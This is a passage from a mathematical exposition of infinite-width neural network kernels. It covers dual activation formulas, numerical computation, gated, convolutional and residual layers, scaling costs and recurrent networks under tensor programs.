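For the sine, $\sin u\sin v=\frac12[\cos(u-v)-\cos(u+v)]$. A zero-mean Gaussian $w$ satisfies $\mathbb E[\cos w]=e^{-\operatorname{Var}(w)/2}$, and the variances of $u\mp v$ are $q+q'\mp2r$. Substituting them gives the entry in the table. Shifting the sine by $\pi/4$ removes the $u+v$ term, and what remains depends only on $q+q'-2r$, which in the first layer is proportional to the squared distance between the inputs. The first-layer kernel is therefore the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\text{const}\cdot\|x-x'\|^2}$.

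Hermite polynomials $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ are the polynomials that are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian distribution: $h_0=1$, $h_1=z$, $h_2=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on. For two standard Gaussians $z,z'$ with correlation $c$, they satisfy

$$\mathbb E[h_j(z)h_k(z')]=\begin{cases}c^k & j=k\\ 0 & j\ne k.\end{cases}$$

Every polynomial is a finite sum of Hermite polynomials, so its dual activation is a polynomial in $c$. For example, $z^2=1+\sqrt2\,h_2(z)$ gives $1+2c^2$. Polynomial activations are unusual in that depth enlarges the kernel's function space. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that with degree $m$ and $\ell$ hidden layers, the kernel can represent only polynomials of degree up to $m^\ell$.

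GELU takes more work. Tsuchida and colleagues extended Williams's dummy-parameter method, with one parameter inside each $\Phi$. With $D=(1+q)(1+q')-r^2$, their result is

$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\frac r4+\frac r{2\pi}\arctan\frac r{\sqrt D}+\frac{qq'D+r^2}{2\pi(1+q)(1+q')\sqrt D}.$$

The same formula follows from a general rule for multiplying an activation by its own input. If $S(q,q',r)$ is the dual activation of $\phi$, integrating by parts twice gives

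$$\mathbb E[u\phi(u)\,v\phi(v)]=rS+2r\Bigl(q\frac{\partial S}{\partial q}+q'\frac{\partial S}{\partial q'}\Bigr)+(qq'+r^2)\frac{\partial S}{\partial r}.$$

Since $\Phi(u)=\frac12+\frac12\operatorname{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$, its dual activation is Williams's arcsine with different constants, and three derivatives turn that into the GELU kernel.

ELU is the only entry in the table without a closed form as defined here. On the quadrant where $u$ and $v$ are both negative, the integrand contains $e^{u+v}$. Completing the square absorbs this factor but shifts the mean of the Gaussian, so the corner of the quadrant is no longer at the centre of the distribution. The probability of the quadrant is then given by the bivariate normal distribution function, which is not elementary in general. Tsuchida and colleagues warn that the formula exponentiates the variances, which can make regression with many data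 points numerically unstable, and they left ELU out of their benchmarks.

They used the formulas mainly to study depth. ReLU pulls all correlations towards 1. GELU does not always do this, and its effect depends on the scale of the inputs. One GELU layer changes a correlation of 0.5 to 0.535 at variance 1 and to 0.606 at variance 100, where GELU behaves almost like ReLU (0.609). When they fitted noisy functions on a circle with kernels of up to 100 layers, the ReLU kernel underfitted as depth grew and the GELU kernel overfitted. No kernel was consistently best on standard regression datasets.

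### The derivative term of the NTK

The NTK recursion also needs $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. Han and colleagues proved that this second integral is a derivative of the one already done:

$$\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]=\frac1{\sqrt{qq'}}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)],$$

with $q$ and $q'$ held fixed. This is the same as differentiating with respect to the covariance $r$.

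This holds because the bivariate Gaussian density $p(u,v)$ satisfies $\partial p/\partial r=\partial^2p/\partial u\,\partial v$. Differentiating the expectation with respect to $r$ therefore replaces $p$ with $\partial^2p/\partial u\,\partial v$, and integrating by parts in $u$ and $v$ moves the derivatives onto $\phi(u)$ and $\phi(v)$.

For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2=2$, the theorem turns $\kappa_1$ into $\kappa_0$:

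$$\kappa_1'(c)=\frac1\pi\Bigl[-\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}+(\pi-\arccos c)+\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\Bigr]=1-\frac{\arccos c}\pi=\kappa_0(c).$$

Strictly, Han and colleagues assume that the activation has a second derivative with finite mean square, which ReLU lacks because its slope jumps at zero. Tsuchida and colleagues had already proved the identity for activations of at most polynomial growth, including ReLU, by treating the derivatives as generalised functions. Both results are related to Price's theorem, an older result that describes how the expectation of a nonlinear function of a Gaussian vector changes with the covariance matrix. *A general version of Price's theorem* (2017) states it precisely.

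The theorem saves a lot of algebra. To get the derivative term for GELU directly, Tsuchida and colleagues had to split it into four expectations. With the theorem, a program can differentiate the known formula automatically. This method also works for a kernel whose activation function nobody has written down.

### Activations without a known formula

No closed-form kernel is known for tanh, the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-u})$, softplus $\log(1+e^u)$ or SiLU (the input times its logistic sigmoid, also called Swish). In *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026) write that the tanh integral has no simple closed form. They replace tanh with $\operatorname{erf}(\frac{\sqrt\pi}2u)$, which has the same slope at zero and never differs from tanh by more than about 0.035. They approximate the logistic sigmoid in the same way. The layer list in the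 documentation for Neural Tangents' *nt.stax* has no closed-form entry for tanh, softplus or SiLU. For the sigmoid, it lists the approximation $\frac12+\frac12\operatorname{erf}(u/2.402)$.

These missing formulas are related. The logistic sigmoid is $\frac12+\frac12\tanh(u/2)$, so a formula for either the sigmoid or tanh gives the other. SiLU is the sigmoid times its input, so the multiplication rule above would then give a formula for SiLU. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, so by the derivative theorem a formula for softplus would give formulas for the other three. These relations do not rule out such a formula.

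The kernels can also be analyzed theoretically without closed-form formulas. Holzmüller and Schölpple's results on eigenvalue decay use only the smoothness of the activation, and they cover all four functions.

### Computing the integral numerically

The lack of a closed-form formula is only a mild obstacle, because the integral is two-dimensional. Besides the interpolation table of Lee, Bahri and colleagues, there are two standard ways to compute it.

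Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a grid. As in the ReLU derivation, we write $u$ and $v$ in terms of two independent Gaussians. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the roots of the $N$th Hermite polynomial in the convention with weight $e^{-x^2}$, and let $w_i$ be the matching weights, which standard numerical software supplies. Then

$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]\approx\frac1\pi\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^Nw_iw_j\;\phi\bigl(\sqrt{2q}\,x_i\bigr)\,\phi\bigl(\sqrt{2q'}\,(c\,x_i+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,x_j)\bigr).$$

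For the sine at variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the exact value is $e^{-1}\sinh(0.5)=0.1917$. Three nodes per variable give 0.1730, and five (25 grid points) give 0.1913, an error of 0.2%. Han and colleagues found that the error falls exponentially with $N$ for smooth activations, but only as a power of $N$ for ReLU and the absolute value, because polynomials fit a kink poorly.

The alternative is a truncated Hermite series. For each variance, expand the rescaled activation as $\phi(\sqrt q\,z)=\sum_kb_k(q)\,h_k(z)$, where $b_k(q)=\mathbb E[\phi(\sqrt q\,z)h_k(z)]$ is a one-dimensional integral. Orthogonality then gives

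$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\sum_{k=0}^\infty b_k(q)\,b_k(q')\,c^k,$$

and the approximation stops at degree $N$. Daniely and colleagues had this series for inputs of unit length. Han and colleagues extended the approach to inputs of any length and bounded the error.

Their bound assumes that both preactivations have standard deviation at most $\nu$, for some $\nu\ge1$. If the activation has $k\ge2$ suitably well-behaved derivatives, the error is at most of order $N^{-(k-1)/2}$, with a constant that depends on the activation, $\nu$ and the variances. An infinitely smooth activation therefore beats any fixed power of $N$, as long as its derivatives stay under control. For ReLU they prove

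$$\text{error}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^6}{N\sqrt{qq'}}}.$$

This is very pessimistic in the simplest case. At unit variance and $N=4$ the bound is 0.71, larger than the kernel itself, which never exceeds 0.5. But the series for $\kappa_1$ begins

$$\kappa_1(c)=\frac1\pi+\frac c2+\frac{c^2}{2\pi}+\frac{c^4}{24\pi}+\cdots,$$

and these four terms already sum to 0.991 at $c=1$, where the exact value is 1. All the remaining coefficients are positive, so the error is largest there. Differentiating the truncated series to get $\kappa_0$ does much worse, with 0.871 instead of 1. The NTK is thus harder to approximate than the NNGP kernel when the activation has a kink.

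The classification experiments of Han and colleagues are consistent with this. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kernels computed by quadrature performed almost the same as exact ones for smooth activations. The notable outlier was the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

They also compared the Hermite series with Monte Carlo estimation, which draws random weight vectors $w$ and averages $\phi(w\cdot x)\phi(w\cdot x')$. The test used 1,000 random inputs in 256 dimensions, six activations (ReLU, absolute value, sine, Gaussian, erf and GELU) and series of degree 1 to 20, with ten repetitions. For the same computing time, the series had a smaller error than Monte Carlo for all six activations. The sine and the Gaussian benefited most from their smoothness.

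### Gated units

Many current language models replace the single activation function in their feed-forward layers with a gated linear unit, which computes the product $a\,\phi(b)$. Here $a$ and $b$ are weighted sums of the same inputs, with separate weights. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines ReGLU as the version where $\phi$ is ReLU, GEGLU as the version with GELU, and SwiGLU as the version with SiLU.

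Suppose the two sets of weights are independent, with the same variance, and neither branch has a bias inside the product beyond the one already in $K$. Write $a,b$ for the values on input $x$ and $a',b'$ for those on $x'$. In the infinite-width limit, the pair $(a,a')$ is Gaussian with covariances given by $K$, the pair $(b,b')$ has the same distribution, and the two pairs are independent. The expectation therefore factorises:

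$$\mathbb E[a\phi(b)\,a'\phi(b')]=\mathbb E[aa']\;\mathbb E[\phi(b)\phi(b')]=K(x,x')\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)].$$

By the same argument, if a network multiplies the outputs of any two branches unit by unit and the branches have independent weights, their NNGP kernels also multiply. Neural Tangents has a layer for such products.

The NTK follows from the product rule. If $f$ and $g$ are the outputs of the two branches, then $\nabla(fg)=g\nabla f+f\nabla g$. The inner product of this gradient at two inputs has four terms. The two cross terms pair a gradient through one branch with a gradient through the other. They vanish at infinite width, because they average products of independent zero-mean weights. What remains is

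$$\Theta_{fg}=\Theta_f\,K_g+K_f\,\Theta_g.$$

For a gated layer, $f=a$ has NNGP kernel $K$ and NTK $\Theta_{\text{old}}$. The branch $g=\phi(b)$ has $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ and $\Theta_{\text{old}}\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. Adding the next layer's own parameters gives

$$\Theta_{\text{new}}=K_{\text{new}}+\sigma_w^2\,\Theta_{\text{old}}\Bigl(\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+K\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\Bigr).$$

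A gated unit has closed-form kernels whenever its $\phi$ does, as in ReGLU and GEGLU. SwiGLU, the usual choice in open language models, has no known formula because SiLU has none, but its kernels can be computed equally well by quadrature. GELU and SiLU are also products of an input and a gate, but the two factors share the same weights, so the expectations don't factorise and require the multiplication rule.

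Gating reduces the kernel similarity between different inputs. In the earlier example of two inputs with correlation 0.5 and variance 1, in a network with one hidden layer, no biases and $\sigma_w^2=2$, the NNGP kernel is 0.609 with ReLU and $0.5\times0.609=0.304$ with ReGLU. The NTK, relative to its value for identical inputs, drops from 0.471 to 0.259. However, a ReGLU layer with these settings squares the variance, so a deep stack without normalisation is unstable: any variance below 1 shrinks towards zero and any variance above 1 grows without bound.

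Lyu and colleagues connect this change in the kernel to training speed. They use a common initialisation in which the output weights are much smaller than the gate's weights, so the gradient through $a$'s weights is negligible. The ReGLU kernel matrix is then approximately the ReLU one multiplied, entry by entry, by $x\cdot x'/d$. In their analysis, for $m$ Gaussian training inputs in $d$ dimensions, with $m>d+1$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is of order $m/d^2$, compared with $m/d$ for ReLU. Gradient descent converges faster when this ratio is smaller. In their experiments on trained models, including GPT-2, gating had little effect on the gap between training and test loss, which suggests that it mainly helps optimisation.

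### Choosing an activation for a given kernel

One can also start from a kernel and find an activation that produces it. Suppose all inputs have the same length, scaled so that the first preactivations have variance 1. The kernel of a fully connected network then depends only on the correlation $c$, so we can write it as $K(c)$. Schoenberg proved that such a function is a valid kernel in every input dimension exactly when $K(c)=\sum_k a_k c^k$, where the coefficients $a_k$ are non-negative and have a finite sum.

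Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2022), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that one hidden layer without biases can realise every one of these kernels. The recipe is

$$\phi=\sum_k\pm\sqrt{a_k}\,h_k\ \text{ for the NNGP kernel},\qquad \phi=\sum_k\pm\sqrt{\frac{a_k}{1+k}}\,h_k\ \text{ for the NTK},$$

with any choice of signs. The NNGP half follows from the Hermite series and goes back to Daniely and colleagues. For the NTK, the derivative theorem gives $\Theta(c)=K(c)+c\,K'(c)$, which multiplies the $k$th coefficient by $1+k$, and the recipe divides it out again.

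As a test, Simon and colleagues took seven target kernels, three of them from deep networks, fitted each with a polynomial of degree 5, and built the matching activations. The NTKs of random networks with one hidden layer of $2^{18}$ units were close to the targets. They also designed a network that clearly outperformed ReLU networks on an artificial parity problem.

Adding layers removes some kernels from this set and adds none. Composing two nonlinear layers composes their power series, so the degrees of polynomials multiply. A cubic NNGP kernel therefore requires exactly one nonlinear hidden layer, because 3 is prime. This concerns only which kernels are available at infinite width, so it doesn't show that shallow finite networks learn as well as deep ones.

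Because the signs are free, very different activations can share a kernel. On inputs of unit variance, $e^{u-1}$ and $\sqrt2\sin(u+\frac\pi4)$ both have the dual activation $e^{c-1}$. Their Hermite coefficients have the same magnitudes, but the exponential's are all positive, while the sine's change sign every two terms. At other variances the two kernels differ, as the table shows.

Matching a kernel at every input length is harder. Shankar and colleagues proposed the kernel $\sqrt{qq'}\,e^{c-1}$, which performed better than the ReLU NTK on various tasks, and Han and colleagues list its activation as unknown. No pointwise activation can produce it at all lengths. The factor $\sqrt{qq'}$ requires the activation to be positively homogeneous, so its graph must be two straight lines meeting at zero. The dual activation of such a function is the leaky ReLU formula up to scale and reflection,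 which does not match $e^{c-1}$. The closest such function, matched at $c=\pm1$, has slope 1.411 for positive inputs and $-0.096$ for negative ones. Han and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network with this activation on CIFAR-10, and its test accuracy was higher than with ReLU, GELU or erf.

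## Convolution, average pooling and skip connections

A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image. Each hidden layer has many channels, each holding one number per *position*. A position can be a pixel in an image, a word in a text or a node in a graph. In the infinite-width limit, the number of channels goes to infinity while the number of positions stays finite.

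For a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel recursion now tracks an array of covariances. The entry $K(a,b)$ is the covariance between the preactivations at position $a$ of $x$ and position $b$ of $x'$, in the same channel. Convolution, average pooling and skip connections are all linear, so they only average or add entries of this array. The only integral is still the two-dimensional one for the activation function, so a network has closed-form kernels whenever its activation function does.

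### The recursion with positions

Take a one-dimensional convolution of width $q$, applied to $n$ channels with activations $y_k(a)$. Channel $j$ of the next layer is

$$h_j(a)=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{qn}}\sum_{\delta=0}^{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_{jk\delta}\,y_k(a+\delta)+\sigma_b\beta_j.$$

The weights $\omega_{jk\delta}$ don't depend on $a$, so preactivations at different positions of one channel are correlated. Different channels have independent weights. The sum over $k$ runs over infinitely many channels, so by the central limit theorem the preactivations at all positions of both inputs are jointly Gaussian.

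Write $C(a,b)=\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ for the covariance after the activation function, where $u$ is the preactivation at position $a$ of $x$ and $v$ the one at position $b$ of $x'$. This is the same dual activation as before, evaluated once for every pair of positions. The convolution then gives

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{q}\sum_{\delta=0}^{q-1}C(a+\delta,b+\delta)+\sigma_b^2.$$

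Weights at different offsets are independent with mean zero, so their products average to zero and only terms with equal offsets remain. A convolution therefore averages the array along its diagonals.

Average pooling uses no random weights. It replaces a window of positions with its mean, and the covariance of two means is the mean of the covariances over all pairs of terms, one from each window. The same argument applies to every fixed linear operation on positions. The table lists the results, where $C$ is the array that enters the layer, $P$ is the number of positions, and $W_a$ is the window of $s$ positions around $a$.

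| Layer | Covariance after the layer |
|---|---|
| Convolution of width $q$ | $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{q}\sum_\delta C(a+\delta,b+\delta)+\sigma_b^2$ |
| Average pooling over windows | $\frac1{s^2}\sum_{a'\in W_a}\sum_{b'\in W_b}C(a',b')$ |
| Sum pooling over windows | the same without the factor $1/s^2$ |
| Global average pooling | $\frac1{P^2}\sum_{a,b}C(a,b)$ |
| Flattening | $\frac1P\sum_a C(a,a)$ |
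| Graph aggregation | $\sum_{a',b'}A_{a'a}\,C(a',b')\,A'_{b'b}$ |
| Skip connection | $K_1(a,b)+K_2(a,b)$ |

Flattening combines all positions and channels into one vector, which feeds into a dense output layer. That layer has independent weights for every position, so its kernel includes only the covariances between the same position in the two inputs.

In a graph network, each node adds up the values of its neighbours, so the new entry for nodes $a$ and $b$ sums the covariances over all pairs of a neighbour of $a$ and a neighbour of $b$. The matrices $A$ and $A'$ in the table contain the edges of the two input graphs, which can differ and can have weights. This rule appears in Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.stax.linear* (2019), part of the Neural Tangents library, and follows the graph neural tangent kernel of Du and colleagues.

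The NTK also becomes an array over pairs of positions. An activation function multiplies each entry $\Theta(a,b)$ by $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. Pooling, aggregation and flattening act on this array as they act on $C$. A convolution or dense layer averages the array, multiplies it by $\sigma_w^2$, and adds $K_{\text{new}}$ for the layer's own parameters.

### An example with three positions

Let the inputs have one channel and three positions, with $x=(1,1,-1)$ and $x'=(-1,1,1)$. The second input is the first one shifted by one place, with the last value moved to the front. Apply a convolution of width 2 that wraps around at the end, with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no biases. It reads the patches $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ from $x$ and $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ from $x'$. Half the inner product of each pair of patches gives

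$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the variances are 1, so these numbers are also correlations. Now apply ReLU, and set $\sigma_w^2=2$ in the output layer. Including that factor of 2, each entry $c$ becomes $\kappa_1(c)$, with $\kappa_1(1)=1$, $\kappa_1(0)=1/\pi=0.318$ and $\kappa_1(-1)=0$:

$$2C=\begin{pmatrix}0.318&1&0.318\\0&0.318&1\\1&0.318&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With flattening, the NNGP kernel is the mean of the diagonal, $(0.318+0.318+0)/3=0.212$. The value for $x$ with itself is 1, so the two inputs are very different under this kernel. The mean excludes the three entries equal to 1, which compare identical patches, because they are all off the diagonal.

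With global average pooling, the kernel is the mean of all nine entries, $0.475$. The kernel of $x$ with itself is also $0.475$, because the array for that pair contains the same nine numbers in a different order. The kernel therefore does not distinguish $x$ from its shifted copy, as expected, since a network that averages over all positions gives the same output for both.

The NTK behaves similarly. Its entries before the final averaging are $\kappa_1(c)+c\,\kappa_0(c)$, which equals 2, 0.318 and 0 for correlations $c$ of 1, 0 and −1. Flattening gives 0.212 for the two different inputs and 2 for identical inputs, while pooling gives 0.808 in both cases.

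With flattening, the output also depends only on the entries $C(a,a)$, which depend only on equal-position entries one layer down, and so on to the input. The correlations between different positions, which exist because the positions share weights, therefore do not affect the output, and a network with separate weights at every position has the same kernels as the convolutional one. Sharing weights can help in a finite network, but Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that the resulting equivariance to shifts benefits convolutional networks only when they are narrow and far from the kernel limit.

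### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, giving $z+g(z)$. If the block $g$ ends in a layer of random weights, the covariance between $z$ and $g(z)$ is zero, because those weights have mean zero and are independent of $z$. The kernels of the two branches then add, and so do their NTKs.

A ReLU block with a skip connection, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases changes the correlation between two inputs of equal variance from $c$ to $\frac12(c+\kappa_1(c))$. Two such blocks raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.600, while two ordinary layers raise it to 0.684. Skip connections therefore slow the drift of all correlations towards 1, but the variance doubles with every block unless we rescale the sum.

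Adding the kernels requires the branches to be independent. If both branches are plain copies of $z$, their sum is $2z$, with covariance $4K$, but adding the kernels gives $2K$. In its code for branching layers, Google (2019) warns users to put at least one layer of random weights in each branch, because the program assumes independence without checking it. One branch can still be a plain copy if the other ends in fresh random weights.

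Novak and colleagues used these rules to compute the kernel of a 28-layer wide residual network, an image classifier built from such blocks. They also estimated the kernel by averaging over finite random networks, and the estimate approached the computed kernel as they used more channels and more networks. In classifying CIFAR-10 images, the residual network's kernel did best, followed by a convolutional kernel without pooling and then a fully connected one.

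### Why an activation function needs random weights before it

The dual activation formulas require $u$ and $v$ to be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, which a convolution or dense layer with random weights guarantees. After an activation function, this property no longer holds. The output of a ReLU, for example, is never negative.

Suppose a network applies ReLU twice in a row to preactivations with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The second ReLU changes nothing because its input is already non-negative, so the expected product is still $\kappa_1(0.5)/2=0.304$. If we instead put the first ReLU's results through the ReLU formula again, we get 0.171. Dividing by the value for identical inputs gives 0.684 instead of the correct 0.609. The formula applies to inputs that are negative half the time and get set to zero, but the first ReLU leaves no negative inputs.

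The network with two stacked activation functions still has an infinite-width limit and a kernel, because the composition $\phi_2(\phi_1(u))$ is itself an activation function with its own two-dimensional integral. But chaining the formulas for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ does not compute that integral.

Average pooling between the two activation functions makes the problem harder. The pooled value averages only a few positions, so it does not become Gaussian as the width grows. The expectation then involves the preactivations at every position in both windows, which makes it an eight-dimensional integral for windows of four pixels. Pooling directly after a convolution avoids this problem because averages of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so an activation function can follow immediately.

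Neural Tangents enforces the rule in code. In *Source code for neural_tangents._src.stax.elementwise*, every activation function marks its output as non-Gaussian and raises an error if its input already has that mark. Convolution and dense layers remove the mark, and pooling leaves it unchanged.

### The cost of pooling

These kernels are explicit but take a lot of time and memory to compute. Each pair of images needs one covariance per position in each layer without pooling, and one per pair of positions with it. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32=1{,}024$ pixels, so pooling raises the count from about a thousand to about a million. The dataset's 60,000 images form 1.8 billion pairs, so a single layer at full resolution requires nearly $2\times10^{15}$ evaluations of the dual activation with pooling. Novak and colleagues give the time and memory per layer for $m$ images with $P$ pixels as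 proportional to $m^2P^2$ with pooling, $m^2P$ without it, and $m^2$ for a fully connected network.

With pooling, doubling the width and height of the images multiplies the computation by 16. The final kernel matrix stays the same size because it has one entry per pair of images. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) derives kernels for networks that respect symmetries such as quarter turns combined with shifts. Its experiments use images shrunk from $224\times224$ to $32\times32$ pixels to save time, which reduces the number of position pairs by a factor of 2,401.

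For each pair of graphs with $V$ nodes, Google's code needs memory proportional to $V^2$. Aggregation takes time proportional to $V^3$ if the code stores the edges as a full matrix, or to $V^2+E^2+VE$ if it stores the $E$ edges as a list.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the NTK of convolutional ReLU networks. The algorithm runs the recursion above on GPUs, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to $m^2P^2$ times the depth. Researchers had previously thought exact kernels with pooling were out of reach for a dataset like CIFAR-10, and had estimated them from random finite networks. The paper's best kernel, for an 11-layer network with global average pooling, classified 77.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best kernel without pooling reached 66.03%.

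They also trained finite networks with 1,024 channels, without data augmentation or batch normalisation. With pooling, these reached 82.92% accuracy at 11 layers, 5.5 points above the kernel. Without pooling, the kernels did better than the finite networks at depths of three to six layers but worse at greater depths. In a larger comparison, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues later found the same broad pattern, with kernels beating finite fully connected networks but not finite convolutional ones.

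Depth matters more in convolutional kernels than in fully connected ones. With pooling, accuracy rose from 70.47% at 3 layers to 77.43% at 11, then fell slightly at 21. Depth probably helps because each convolution enlarges the area of the image that a position depends on. With $3\times3$ filters, two convolutions cover $5\times5$ pixels and ten cover $21\times21$.

### Sketching

Sketching gives each image a feature vector $\psi(x)$ such that $\psi(x)\cdot\psi(x')$ approximates the kernel. This takes one computation per image instead of one per pair, so the work grows in proportion to the number of images. Ordinary linear regression on the vectors then replaces regression with the large kernel matrix.

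To build the vectors, Han and colleagues first approximate the dual activation by a polynomial in the correlation $c$. Each power $c^k$ is the inner product of two long vectors, each containing all products of $k$ coordinates of one normalised input. A random linear map compresses these vectors to a manageable length while roughly preserving their inner products. For convolutional kernels, the running time grows linearly with the number of pixels, while that of the exact method grows quadratically.

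Their main result is a 106-fold speed-up for Myrtle-5, a five-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the exact kernel took about 151 GPU-hours and the sketched features took about 1.4. But the sketched network, which had no pooling, reached at most 78.13% accuracy, compared with 86–87% for the exact kernel. The 78.13% came from a scaled version of the kernel $\sqrt{qq'}\,e^{c-1}$, and sketched ReLU features reached 75.56%.

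The paper's phrase "without loss of accuracy" refers to a 12-fold speed-up. With less training data and a $20{,}000\times20{,}000$ matrix, the exact kernel reached about 77% accuracy in 16.8 GPU-hours, and the sketch reached similar accuracy in a twelfth of the time. The 106-fold speed-up came with a loss of eight or nine percentage points. Part of that loss may come from leaving out pooling, which made a large difference in the experiments of Arora and colleagues.

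### The best results for fixed kernels

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, kept the exact kernel and spread the computation over many GPUs. They estimate that computing a Myrtle kernel on CIFAR-10 takes around 300 GPU-hours, compared with less than one GPU-minute for a Gaussian kernel, but the Myrtle kernel lowers the test error from around 40% to 10%. By adding altered copies of the images until the training set was 20 times larger, they reached 91.2% accuracy, the best result so far for a fixed infinite-width kernel.

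Such large kernel matrices are hard to store as well as compute. For their largest dataset, five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, the matrix took up about 100 terabytes. They solved the linear equations with an iterative method that only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. On 1.6 million of these images, this method was more accurate than four approximations that reduced the computation by replacing the matrix with a simpler one or splitting the data into parts.

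The test loss fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples over four to five orders of magnitude. It fell fastest for the Myrtle kernel with pooling, more slowly for a convolutional kernel without pooling, and slowest for a fully connected one. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of $64\times64$ images, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy and did better at full resolution than on shrunken copies. The most useful settings also require the most computation.

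Kernels that adapt to the data score higher. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) reports 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the roughly 95% of standard residual networks. The method applies the same convolutional recursion but learns the covariance matrix at each layer, so the result is neither an NNGP kernel nor an NTK. It also avoids the full covariance array by summarising the training set with a much smaller number of learned reference points.

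## Recurrent networks and the general theorem on tensor programs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a vector of $n$ numbers, called the state, and updates it after each item. In the simplest version, the state after item $x_t$ is

$$s_t=\phi(h_t),\qquad h_t=Ws_{t-1}+Ux_t+b,$$

with $s_0=0$. After the last item, the $T$th, the network outputs $a\cdot s_T/\sqrt n$. All parameters are independent zero-mean Gaussians, with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ for the entries of $W$, $\sigma_U^2/d$ for those of $U$ (where $d$ is the dimension of an item), $\sigma_b^2$ for $b$ and $\sigma_a^2$ for $a$.

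Unrolled in time, the recurrent network is a dense network with $T$ hidden layers that receives a new item at every layer. All the layers share the same matrix $W$, whereas in the earlier arguments each layer had its own weights. The limit still exists, and its kernels have a closed form for ReLU and the error function. The proof method also covers almost every other standard architecture.

### One matrix at every step

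In a dense network, the activations that enter a layer don't depend on that layer's weights. Given those activations, each preactivation is a sum with fresh Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, points out that this argument fails when the layers share $W$. The network uses $W$ to compute the state $s_2$, so $s_2$ depends on $W$. Given $s_1$ and $Ws_1$, the entries of $W$ are no longer independent Gaussians, so $Ws_2$ is not a sum with fresh weights.

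A technique called Gaussian conditioning repairs the argument. Knowing $g_2=Ws_1$ only reveals how $W$ acts along the direction of $s_1$. On everything perpendicular to $s_1$, $W$ still acts like a fresh Gaussian matrix. So we split $s_2$ into a part along $s_1$ and a perpendicular part:

$$s_2=\rho\,s_1+s_\perp,\quad \rho=\frac{s_1\cdot s_2}{s_1\cdot s_1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Ws_2=\rho\,g_2+Ws_\perp.$$

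The first term repeats the old vector $g_2$, and the second is new Gaussian noise. In the limit, $\rho$ is a fixed number, so $g_2$ and $g_3=Ws_2$ are jointly Gaussian. Each coordinate of $g_2$ has variance $\sigma_w^2\,s_1\cdot s_1/n$, so its covariance with the same coordinate of $g_3$ is $\rho$ times that, which equals $\sigma_w^2\,s_1\cdot s_2/n$. Reusing $W$ has no effect other than this covariance between time steps.

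We therefore have to track covariances between all pairs of time steps. Write $K(t,t')$ for the covariance between the preactivation at step $t$ of sequence $x$ and the one at step $t'$ of sequence $x'$, in the same unit. Then

$$K(t,t')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_U^2\,\frac{x_t\cdot x'_{t'}}d+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the preactivations one step earlier, at step $t-1$ of $x$ and step $t'-1$ of $x'$. If $t$ or $t'$ is 1, the first term is zero. The kernel of the output is $\sigma_a^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ at the last steps of the two sequences. The only integral is the two-dimensional one from the dense case, so the kernel has a closed form whenever the dual activation does.

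### Sequences aligned at their ends

The entry $K(t,t')$ depends on $K(t-1,t'-1)$, which depends on $K(t-2,t'-2)$, and so on. If the network gives an output only after the last item, the kernel compares the last items of the two sequences, then the second-to-last items, and continues backwards until the shorter sequence ends. An output that averages the states over time would need the entries for all pairs of steps, as average pooling does in a convolutional network.

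This example uses a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_a^2=2$, $\sigma_U^2=1$ and no biases, and items A, B and C that are mutually orthogonal vectors of squared length $d$. For the sequences AB and CB, $K(1,1)=0$ because A and C are orthogonal. At the second step, $K(2,2)=\kappa_1(0)+1=1.318$ and each sequence has variance 2, so the correlation is 0.659. The table gives the results for four pairs, with the NNGP kernel scaled to equal 1 between a sequence and itself.

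| Sequences | Correlation of the last preactivations | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CB | 0.659 | 0.720 |
| AB and AC | 0.500 | 0.609 |
| AB and BA | 0.159 | 0.402 |
| AB and B | 0.707 | 0.755 |

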